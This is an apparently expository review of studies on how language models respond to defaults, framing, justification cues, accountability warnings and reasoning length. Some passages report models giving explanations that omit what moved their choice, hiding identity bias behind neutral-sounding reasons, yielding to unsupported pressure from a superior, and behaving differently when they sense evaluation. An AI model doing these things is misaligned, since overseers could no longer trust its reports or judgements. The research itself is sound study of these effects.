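A default is also described in words, such as "pre-selected" or "suggested". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether these words matter in two games where individual and group interests conflict. In each game, the model makes one decision as a member of a group of four.

In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes *X* tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025*X* to the player who took it. The group does best if everyone takes about 11. If each player does the best they can given what the others take, everyone takes about 18. The resource collapses if the group takes more than 92 in total.

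In the contribution game, each player gives between 0 and 30 tokens to a common project. The project succeeds if the group gives at least 60, so a fair share is 15. If the group falls short, the players lose what they gave.

The researchers filled in a number for the model and measured how much more likely the model became to choose it. For a default *d*,

net pull = *P*(*d* with the default) − *P*(*d* without a default).

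Suppose a model takes 26 tokens with probability 0.05 when there is no default and 0.62 when the prompt has 26 filled in. (These numbers are invented.) The net pull is the difference, 0.57. A net pull of 0 means the default didn't change the probability of that number, and a negative net pull means the default made the model less likely to choose it. The researchers read the probabilities directly from seven models.

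Net pull has a lower ceiling when the model already favours the default option. If a model takes 18 tokens with probability 0.70 without a default, making 18 the default can add at most 0.30. In the extraction game, the average net pull was 0.58 for defaults that differed from a model's most likely choice and 0.25 for defaults that matched it. The ceiling may explain at least part of this gap, so the gap isn't good evidence that models are especially drawn to defaults they would otherwise reject.

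Each prompt stated the number and then added one of four sentences. The table shows the average net pull of each sentence, with *N* standing for the number.

| Sentence | Extraction game | Contribution game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value *N* has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
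| "A value of *N* is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests *N*; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but "select whatever number you prefer" produced the weakest pull toward the default in both games. Saving effort can't explain why these models followed defaults, since they had to write out a number either way. If they followed defaults mainly because a default implies a recommendation, "the system suggests" should have strengthened the pull in both games, but it did so only in the extraction game.

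The averages don't show how much some individual models changed with the wording. With 18 filled in, Llama 3.3 70B chose 18 with a probability of at least 0.99 under three of the sentences and 0.00 under "select whatever number you prefer". With 26 filled in, Qwen3.5 9B chose 26 with probabilities of 0.27, 0.90, 0.00 and 0.90 under the four sentences, in the order of the table. The default number also matters. Under "select whatever number you prefer", GPT-5.1 chose a default of 18 with probability 0.22 but a default of 26 with probability 0.97. If all four players took 26 tokens, they would extract 104 and the resource would collapse.

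Montero-Porras and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that wording determines the pull of a default more than the choice of model does. In the contribution game, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to the default under any wording, while Llama 3.3 70B had an average net pull of 0.96 under the first sentence. These differences between models are larger than those between the average effects of the four sentences. However, GPT-5.4 did respond strongly in the extraction game, with an average net pull of 0.63.

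Susceptibility therefore depends on the combination of model and prompt, including the decision the prompt describes. A company can't rely on a general finding about whether GPT-5.4 follows defaults, and has to test the sentence its own software uses. These results come from single answers without reasoning, and they exclude Claude and Gemini because the method needs access to probabilities.

### Are sellers already adapting?

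If agents respond to the wording of product pages, sellers have a reason to change it. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for such changes on Etsy, and they calculated their measure of predictability in three steps:

1. GPT-5 Mini decides whether to select or pass over each listing. The researchers then balance the sample so that half of the decisions are "select".
2. They train one copy of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict these decisions from the text, and another to predict them without it.
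3. For each listing, they calculate log₂ *P*(decision with the text) − log₂ *P*(decision without the text).

Without the text, the smaller model gives each decision a probability of about 0.5. If it gives the correct decision a probability of 0.8 after reading the text, the text provides log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or 0.68 bits of information. The maximum average is 1 bit.

Listings from before the release of ChatGPT averaged 0.645 bits, which is 0.355 below the maximum. Later listings averaged 0.143 bits more. This is roughly equivalent to raising the probability of the correct decision from 78% to 86%.

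A higher score means that the model's decision is easier to predict, not that an agent is more likely to buy the product. The word "junk", for example, raises the score by making it more predictable that the model will reject the listing.

When Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5 Mini rewrite old listings without changing the facts, the score rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-assisted writing alone doesn't account for the increase. After ChatGPT's release, the score didn't rise for descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates. On Etsy, the score was flat before the release and jumped soon afterwards. It then declined, and rose again from late 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search live web pages. Controlling for price, reviews and discounts reduced the increase to 0.117 bits.

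The timing fits the idea that sellers adapted to AI, but this was not a randomized experiment, so other changes in the market could have contributed. The data also come from a snapshot taken in November 2025, so the older listings are those that had stayed online for about three years or more, and they may differ from new ones in ways that affect the score. The flat trend before ChatGPT makes a gradual effect of age less likely, but it doesn't rule out every such difference.

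The study also doesn't show what sellers intended. Among recent listings the model would select, those with higher scores had more reviews, a rough sign of more sales, so sellers may just have copied what sold well. To find out whether the new wording changes what agents buy, researchers would have to randomly assign old and new descriptions to the same products and record the agents' purchases.

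## Does having to give reasons, or to answer for a choice, change it?

People often choose differently when they have to explain themselves, because they lean towards the option that is easiest to defend, which isn't always the best one.

In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), the consumer researcher Itamar Simonson studied how adding a third option affects the choice between two others, A and B. More people choose B if the new option is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A (the attraction effect), or if it makes B the middle option (the compromise effect). Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. The new option doesn't improve B, but it gives people a reason they can offer for choosing B.

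Shafir, Simonson and Tversky argue in *Reason-Based Choice* (1993) that people facing a hard decision look for reasons for and against each option, and that the wording of the question influences which reasons they use. In one example, respondents decided a custody case between Parent A, who was average in every way, and Parent B, who was very close to the child and earned more, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of the respondents asked which parent should be awarded custody, 64% chose B. Of those asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% chose B. These two figures would add up to 100% if the wording made no difference. They add up to more because B offers more reasons both to award custody and to deny it.

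Lacking a reason can also change a choice. In another example, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The holiday was bought by 54% of those who imagined passing and 57% of those who imagined failing. Of those told that they didn't yet know the result, only 32% bought it, and 61% chose to pay $5 to keep the offer open until they did. Students who passed could treat the holiday as a celebration, and those who failed could treat it as a consolation, but students who didn't know the result had neither reason to buy it.

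Treats are especially hard to justify. *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* (Okada, 2005) found that people tended to rate a pleasurable product above a comparable practical one when they saw each alone, but tended to choose the practical one when they saw the two side by side.

### When accountability helps people

Accountability adds an audience. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. Three of them matter most for experiments on models:

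- The audience's views are unknown. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards it, which takes little thought.
- People learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. If they find out afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already decided.
- The audience judges the process and not just the outcome. People who answer only for results are more likely to stick with a failing course of action.

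It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

Even under these conditions, accountability mainly corrects errors that come from thinking too little, and it can make other errors worse. Someone who expects to explain a judgement may use an irrelevant detail because ignoring it would be harder to defend. The attraction effect in Simonson's research also grew when people were under pressure to justify their choices. So we can't predict from the human research that a model will choose better just because the prompt mentions a reviewer. The prediction depends on who the reviewer is and when the model is told about the review.

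### Four different manipulations

Studies of models tend to merge four manipulations that can work in different ways. In the earlier example of a travel assistant choosing between two hotels, they would look like this:

- A supplied reason, or justification cue: "Hotel B is next door, so the guest can sleep longer." Calling a product a reasonable treat is another such cue.
- Reasons before choosing: "Write down the reasons for and against each hotel, then choose one."
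- Reasons after choosing: "Choose a hotel, then explain your choice."
- A warning of review: "The travel manager will review your choice."

The order of choice and reasons matters more for a model than for a person. A person can think of reasons silently whichever order a form asks for. For a model, whatever it writes first becomes input to the rest of its answer. If *x* is the prompt and *r* stands for the reasons, a model that writes its reasons first makes choice *c* with probability

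*P*(*c*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) · *P*(*c* | *x*, *r*),

where the sum runs over all the reasons it might write. Suppose the assistant writes about price in 70% of runs and then picks the cheaper hotel 90% of the time. In the other 30% it writes about location and picks the cheaper hotel 20% of the time. Overall, it picks the cheaper hotel in 0.63 + 0.06 = 69% of runs. (These numbers are invented.) If price is simply easier to write about than location, that alone can favour the cheaper hotel, much as an easily stated reason favours an option among people.

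When a model states its choice before its reasons, the written reasons can't affect the choice. The choice affects the reasons instead, so a model that has just picked hotel B will tend to write in favour of it. Asking for reasons can still change the choice, because the request is in the prompt from the start. A reasoning model also generates working text before its visible answer, so it may have reasoned about the options before stating its choice.

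### Explaining before or after the verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compared a standard prompt, which asked for a verdict and then an explanation, with a version that asked for the explanation first. It tested four models on posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also used. Each model had to blame the writer, the other party, both or neither. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all now well behind the frontier.

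Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts on 100 unaltered posts. When the researchers ran the standard prompt three times, the verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. Comparing these figures somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the 8.3% comes from the full collection of posts, while the 100 posts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict and therefore a larger share of borderline cases.

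Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of the verdicts. This change has no bearing on reasons, but its effect was about as large as that of putting the explanation first, which makes it harder to attribute the changed verdicts to the order of the explanation. The two changes did shift the verdicts in different directions. On the same 100 posts, the models put all the blame on one party in 71.0% of standard verdicts, 67.2% of those with the explanation first and 78.8% of those with the instructions moved. Writing the explanation first may therefore make a model slightly less likely to put all the blame on one party, but the study can't separate this from a general sensitivity to prompt layout.

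Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested cues inside the posts. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the writer by 1.9 percentage points. Reporting that other people blamed the writer raised it by 4.3 points. The first cue adds only the writer's opinion, but the second gives the model some evidence, as a supplied reason often does, so it can be sensible to change the verdict in response.

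### Structured reasoning and a misleading label

Developers often ask a model judge to work through a list of criteria, hoping this will keep irrelevant details from influencing the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document and could call a tie. The same language model had written both summaries, but in the labelled condition one was attributed to a language model and the other to an older, extractive program, which builds a summary by copying sentences. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

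The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The structured prompt told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The table shows how often each judge preferred the summary that had the language-model label in the labelled condition:

| | Plain, no labels | Plain, labels | Structured, no labels | Structured, labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 10% | 68% |
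| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 11% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 21% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 17% | 87% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 14% | 81% |

Tapwal and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning strengthened the label's effect. The shift from the condition without labels was indeed larger with the structured prompt (55 to 71 points) than with the plain one (29 to 49 points). But the plain judges never called a tie, so their rate started near 50% and had less room to increase. With labels present, four of the five plain judges sided with the label more often than their structured versions did.

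The effect on ties is easier to interpret. The structured judges identified 71% to 84% of pairs as ties without labels, but only 8% to 22% with them. Working through criteria helped these judges identify equally good summaries, but most of that benefit disappeared when there was a label to favour.

The experiment also has two problems. The paper describes the structured method as reasoning before deciding, but the printed prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second. For models that don't reason before answering, any written reasons came too late to affect the verdict, so the difference may come from the mention of criteria. Swapping the labels should have confirmed that the judges were following them, but one part of the paper reports that the plain judges still strongly favoured the labelled side after the swap, while another reports no movement towards the label. The study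 is therefore reasonable evidence that criteria don't protect small judges from labels, but poor evidence that reasoning makes them more vulnerable.

A stricter procedure did much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, and then ranked them. It called 82% to 94% of pairs ties when there were no labels, and almost the same share when there were. Nearly all these pairs deserved a tie, so a judge that had just become less likely to pick a winner would have done equally well. The procedure therefore also needs a test on pairs where one summary is better.

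### Do the reasons mention what moved the choice?

A model can give a sensible explanation that leaves out what changed its choice. To detect this, an experimenter changes one detail, checks whether the choices shift, and looks for that detail in the explanations. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by making "(A)" the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt. The models chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models also often used a hint without mentioning it.

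*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a game about trust. Models guessed which of two urns a coloured chip came from. One urn held mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model saw one chip, and another participant reported the colour of a second. Before using the report, the model had to state the probability that the report was true and explain this number in two or three sentences. A probability of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because the report is then as likely to be false as true. The model didn't know that 80% of the reports were true.

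The researchers varied only the description of the participant. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, set aside reports from white participants 9% of the time and those from "an Indigenous participant" 67% of the time. With 30 sessions per description, the 67% is approximate, but the gap is far too large to be noise. Only 3% of the model's explanations for setting aside the Indigenous participant's reports referred to identity, so reading the explanations alone would rarely reveal that the description had mattered.

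For Black participants, 65% of the explanations did refer to identity. But a model can mention a feature in its explanation without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. In one case, Luna wrote that it did not adjust for the participant's race, gender or profession, and then assigned a reliability of 0.5. Arnold and colleagues also found that models gave the same reason for very different numbers. Luna cited the lack of information about a participant's honesty and chose 0.5, while Claude Opus 5 noted that it had no track record for a participant and chose 0.9.

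*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) compared the reasoning that eight models generated before their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas with the justifications they gave afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted each text by its main type of argument, such as an appeal to values or to consequences. The main type differed between the reasoning and the justification in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Appeals to consequences were about twice as common in the justifications (16%) as in the reasoning (8%), so a reader who saw only the justifications would think the models gave more weight to consequences than their reasoning suggests.

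The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications when they had to answer critical questions about each. Some mismatches may come from inconsistent sorting, though, and Claude and Gemini provided only summaries of their reasoning. A mismatch also doesn't show which text, if either, reflects what determined the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues couldn't test that because they didn't vary the dilemmas.

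The gap between words and behaviour also appears when models work in pairs. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint decision were largely unconnected to how much they had compromised. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanations models give in other studies. Command R, for example, wrote that A1's low number suggested a higher priority. That is a plausible reason for its choice of A1, but the explanation alone can't confirm that it was the actual reason.

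### Scored sessions, with and without feedback

Arnold and colleagues also ran what may be the closest thing to a controlled accountability experiment on models. They extended the urn game to several rounds with the same participant and used three sets of rules. In the first, nobody scored the model. In the second, a program scored the reliability the model stated but never revealed whether a report was true. In the third, the program scored the model and revealed the truth after each round.

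The score for a round was

1 − (*q* − *t*)²,

where *q* is the stated reliability and *t* is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. A model that states 0.5 always scores 0.75. If 80% of reports are true, stating 0.8 earns 0.84 on average. But if only half of them are true, stating 0.8 earns just 0.66. For a model that knows nothing about the participant, 0.5 is therefore the safe answer.

Scoring without feedback pushed three of the five models towards that answer. Luna set aside the first report in 97% to 100% of sessions, depending on the description, and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Without scoring, it had stated an average reliability of 0.81, which was almost exactly right. The larger GPT-5.6 Terra set aside 60% to 87% of first reports, compared with 39% in the earlier single-round test, which had no scoring. Claude Sonnet 5 set aside 73% to 97%, compared with 23% in that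 test. Claude Haiku 4.5 set aside fewer first reports with scoring (10% to 27%) than without it (50% to 90%). Opus 5 didn't change.

Telling these models that their accuracy would count made most of them less accurate. This wasn't necessarily irrational, because the clause gave them a reason to be cautious and they had no feedback showing that caution lowered their scores. In Lerner and Tetlock's terms, this is accountability for outcomes, although the models were told about it before choosing and were scored on accuracy.

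Feedback solved the problem. The reliability Luna stated rose from 0.51 in the first round to 0.76. Terra and Sonnet also started with too little trust and ended close to the true value. Opus started at 0.90 for a Black participant and 0.82 for a white one, and the two estimates converged as evidence came in. By the last rounds, the gap between estimates for Black and white participants was below 0.02 in at least four of the five models.

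Arnold and colleagues credit the combination of scoring and revealed truth, which they describe as holding the model accountable. But they didn't run a condition with feedback and no score. A model that is shown whether each report was true can learn how often the participant is right, even without a score. Feedback alone may well explain the whole effect, and the one condition that added only a score mostly made results worse.

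### Answering to a boss, a colleague or a client

In the human research, it also matters whether people know the views of those they answer to. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested how nine models respond when someone with a stake in a decision disputes it. (This is a different Wang from the one who reviewed experimental economics and the one who studied the vote with lives at stake.) The model works for a senior associate on an audit team and estimates an account balance from a file. In one case, the client has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. The client gives two explanations for the gap but documents only one, so the evidence supports an estimate of $1.4 million, halfway between the two figures.

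After the model gives its estimate, it receives a message that calls the figure too high or too low and asks it to reconsider, but offers no evidence. The message comes from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of the same rank or the client's finance chief. Wang analysed only the runs in which the model's first estimate was the one the evidence supported, so any substantial change was a move away from that evidence.

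The six GPT-6 and Claude models almost never lowered their estimates, doing so in 10 of 538 trials when the partner or colleague asked and in none when the client did. They were more likely to raise them, which was the cautious direction. They did so in 25% of trials when the partner called the estimate too low and in 19% when the colleague did, compared with 4% after a neutral request to confirm or revise it. The client's requests for a higher figure had no significant effect. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate for the partner in 2% of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%. Two of the three open models usually lowered their estimates when the partner asked, Gemma 4 31B in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48.

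Human auditors behave differently, according to the studies that Wang reviews. They follow a superior's instruction and, to some extent, the client's wishes, but in one classic experiment a colleague's advice had no significant effect. The comparison is loose because the superiors in those studies explicitly ordered something improper, while the partner here only disagreed. A partner's review is also a legitimate part of the work under auditing rules, so some movement towards the partner's view may reflect professional norms as much as a wish to please.

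Accountability usually involves a possible reward or punishment, and some of the messages hinted at a reward. The partner mentioned upcoming promotions, or the client mentioned a job opening, and suggested that the auditor would have a good chance if the audit went well. These hints reduced compliance. The nine models together gave way in 52 of 1,484 trials with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 when an unrelated sentence replaced it. When the client made the hint, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in the firm in 611 of 742 trials. When the partner made it, the GPT-6 models referred the matter in 72% of trials and the Claude models in 3%. The reward was for the auditor, not the model, so these results measure whether models recognise an improper offer, not whether they want anything for themselves.

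The unrelated sentences also had an effect. Qwen followed the partner in about 91% of trials when the message contained only the disagreement, but in 42% when it also mentioned a team meeting in the fourth-floor conference room. An experimenter who compared a prompt that included a warning of review with one that had no added text could easily mistake this kind of effect for an effect of accountability.

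Giving way to a challenge can also make a good judgement worse. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), researchers challenged model judges' comparisons of two answers, and 64% of the reversals under a targeted challenge were harmful. Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to defend a decision they have already made, but many of these models abandoned theirs too easily.

### What can accountability mean for a model?

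People respond to accountability because they care about the consequences, such as losing a job, a client or someone's respect. A model in a new conversation has no reputation to protect and, unless the developer adds a memory, has no record of the last review. Two definitions of accountability avoid this difficulty by requiring less of the model. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) start from the usual idea of an actor who must explain its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. They treat the model as a "proxy actor" whose written reasons auditors can examine, without claiming that the model bears moral responsibility. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) defines accountability as a property of the decision itself, which others must be able to examine, justify and contest.

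Both definitions help a company decide what records to keep, but neither explains why a warning of review would change a model's choice. The explanation for people is that they expect consequences. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training, in which developers score its answers. A model may therefore have learned to write differently when a prompt suggests that someone is assessing it. It would be responding to the wording of the prompt, so this could happen even if nobody read the answer.

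A warning may work as an instruction. "A compliance officer will check this" implies that the model should follow the rules and avoid risks. Anti-discrimination prompts are an early example. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differed only in age, race and gender. Without added instructions, the model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. Telling it that discrimination was illegal, or to ignore demographic details, reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15. A score of 0.15 is equivalent to raising a 50% chance of approval to about 54%. The decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

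A similar instruction failed in the urn game. When the prompt told Luna to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, it disregarded 63% to 93% of the reports from every group, including participants with no description. The results may differ because Claude 2.0 had to answer yes or no, while Luna could comply by refusing to trust anyone. An instruction to be fair, or a warning that someone will check for fairness, can therefore push a model towards whichever answer looks safest.

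The exact wording of a scoring clause also matters. Arnold and colleagues had planned to tell the models that they would lose points for hedging towards 0.5, but dropped the sentence after it moved one pilot session from 0.5 to 1.0. They also found that the scoring clause affected the safety filter that screens requests to Claude Fable 5.1. Without the clause, the filter blocked 23% of first rounds with a Black participant and 7% of those with a white participant. With it, the filter blocked none of 120. The clause presumably made the request look more like a harmless game, which is not an effect of accountability.

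A warning of review can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) adjusted how strongly three open models represented being in a test and found that the effect on behaviour varied between models. So a warning won't necessarily make a model more careful, even if the model takes it as a sign of a test.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested warnings of observation more directly. Copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious after a notice that university researchers were evaluating them, that an automated system was evaluating them, or that nobody was watching. In a fourth condition, researchers were the intended audience but weren't evaluating anything. The variety of the models' vocabulary grew over a debate by 24.9% under evaluation by researchers, 20.6% with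 nobody watching and 17.7% with the passive audience. Of these three conditions, only evaluation by researchers and the passive audience differed by a statistically significant amount. Messages were also slightly longer in debates for the passive audience. The notices had some effect on style, but the experiment didn't measure choices, and it provides no clear evidence that models behave differently when watched than when not watched.

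None of these experiments both warns a model, before it chooses, that it will have to defend its choice and varies whether it knows the reviewer's views. A good test would present the same decision with one of four additions: an unrelated sentence, an instruction to be careful, a warning of review by someone with unknown views, or a warning of review by someone who prefers one of the options. If the instruction and the first warning had the same effect, the model would probably be treating the warning as a request for care. If only the second warning changed the choice, and the change was towards the option the reviewer prefers, the model would be responding to that preference.

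## Does more reasoning make a model less sensitive to presentation?

Many current models generate working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Customers can often control its length through a reasoning budget or an effort setting. If longer traces made choices less sensitive to presentation, a company could protect its travel assistant from these effects by changing one setting.

### The prediction from dual-process theory

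Dual-process theory divides human thinking into two kinds. Fast, automatic thinking, often called System 1, produces an intuitive answer. Slow, effortful thinking, called System 2, can check and override that answer. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

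The theory attributes anchoring, framing effects and several other biases to System 1. If a reasoning trace works like System 2, these biases should shrink as the trace gets longer. This is a prediction about behaviour, so testing it doesn't require a model to have two systems inside it.

Even in people, the evidence that reflection protects against nudges is mixed. In the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted for their web-shop test, people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly less susceptible to defaults, but not consistently. Another study they cite found that people were about equally easy to nudge whichever kind of thinking they used.

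### Requested and actual reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the prediction with 30 short business scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing project because of what one has already spent), availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). Each scenario had a control version and a version with the manipulation.

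The seven models came from four families, so that Kraishan could compare reasoning with no reasoning inside each family. Kraishan requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 12,350 calls. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the models actually generated per call, on average:

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
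| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's reasoning clearly grew with the ceiling on reasoning tokens, and it stayed far below the higher ceilings. For GPT-5.1, the system converted the ceiling into an effort level, and all three positive ceilings produced the same level. GPT-5.1 used 116 and 118 tokens at two ceilings that differed eightfold, so comparing only the requested ceilings would have overstated the difference in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest positive ceiling and kept reasoning even at 0, so Kraishan used their non-reasoning counterparts for that condition.

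Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually generated, but experimenters don't fully control this number. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, longer reasoning went with lower bias on eight of nine questions when Claude Opus 4.7 estimated quantities. However, most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that went against their values. The longer reasoning could therefore be a result of the first estimate and not a cause of lower bias. Changing the effort setting avoids this problem, and in two other tasks in the same study, higher effort did reduce bias.

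In Kraishan's data, the best evidence on the effect of the amount of reasoning comes from Claude, because the ceiling on its reasoning changed how much it reasoned. The data from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 provide little evidence, because the amount they reasoned varied mostly for reasons outside the experiment.

### A bias score with a direction

Kraishan's score for each scenario is

*s* = *k* · (μ_T − μ_C) / (*n* − 1).

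Here μ_C and μ_T are the average positions of the chosen option in the control and treatment versions, and *n* is the number of options. The constant *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the answer moves in the direction expected of people. If a model's average choice on an 11-point scale goes from option 4.0 to option 5.6 in the expected direction, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. The absolute value of the score measures how far the answer moved in either direction.

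Reasoning didn't reduce the size of these movements. They were on average 0.031 larger in the reasoning models than in their paired models (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). A typical movement was around a quarter of the scale, so a large average benefit from reasoning is unlikely on these scenarios. No model's bias reliably declined as it generated more tokens, and Claude's hardly changed between no reasoning and several hundred tokens of it.

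More surprisingly, only anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163 and the same direction in all seven models. The framing effect was reversed, at −0.336. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment also had negative averages in every model, but with five scenarios per bias, Kraishan couldn't establish that these reversals were reliable. The score for availability was close to zero.

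Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed models past neutrality, so that they now overcorrect for some human biases. A scoring error could also explain the apparent overcorrection. Some of the benchmark's treatment prompts reverse the answer scale, and the scoring has to undo this. Kraishan reports having done so, but a mistake in that step could shift the scores of all seven models in the same direction and hide a benefit of reasoning. Because Malberg and colleagues found human-like biases with the same benchmark, someone should check the reversed scores against the raw answers. Such an error is less likely to explain the anchoring result, because that result has the expected sign.

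Kraishan also added one line to the anchoring prompts, telling the model to restate every number before answering. This reduced the average score on all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect. The result just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). If the instruction did nothing, all five scenarios would still move in the same direction about 6% of the time (2 × 1/32). Kraishan contrasts the instruction with longer reasoning, which showed no effect, but five scenarios are too few to rule out an equally small effect of reasoning. The instruction is easy enough to add that it is worth testing.

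### Defaults and satisfaction labels

Halimeh and colleagues found that reasoning weakened one nudge and strengthened another. The 3,600 agents in their web shop, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high, made 21,600 decisions. To check that the setting had an effect, the researchers had the models count letters in words, some of them invented. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. For counting the *w*'s in "waspbewwy", it rose from 53.0% to 96.8%.

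With high reasoning, 86% of choices followed the default, down from 92%. But the share that followed the customer-satisfaction label, which the researchers call social influence, rose from 96% to 98%.

The researchers also report these changes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. High reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping the default by 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62) and the odds of choosing the marked product by 1.71 (1.26 to 2.20). The second ratio is large for a change of about two percentage points because odds rise steeply as a share approaches 100%.

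The averages conceal big differences between models. The table gives the estimated share of choices that followed each nudge, first without reasoning and then with high reasoning:

| | Default | Satisfaction label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Larger models* | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| *Smaller models* | | |
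| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → 100% |

With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, which is about what the shop's design would produce with no default, so reasoning eliminated the default effect in that model. Reasoning made little difference to either Claude model. Across the three larger models, high reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping the default by 0.39, compared with 0.77 for the smaller ones. The label's influence grew mainly in the smaller models, where its odds ratio was 2.09.

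Without reasoning, the larger models already chose the marked product almost every time, so reasoning could hardly increase the label's effect. This alone may explain why large and small models differed on the label. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for much of the difference on defaults. Halimeh and colleagues hadn't predicted either pattern and treat both as exploratory.

They interpret the overall result through dual-process theory. On this account, defaults work automatically and reasoning can override them, but reasoning can strengthen the effect of a label, which works only if the chooser takes in its content. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. The label is better evidence of quality than preselection, so an agent that reasons about which product is better would give more weight to the label and less to the default, and both changes would be improvements.

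### Gambles and expected value

Reasoning has clearer benefits in choices between gambles. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many plays, so a 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should prefer this gamble to a guaranteed $5.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models a series of choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched to the gamble almost exactly where its expected value exceeded the guaranteed amount. Models answering without reasoning often chose the gamble at nearly the same rate whatever it was worth. Qwen3 models also showed little loss aversion when reasoning.

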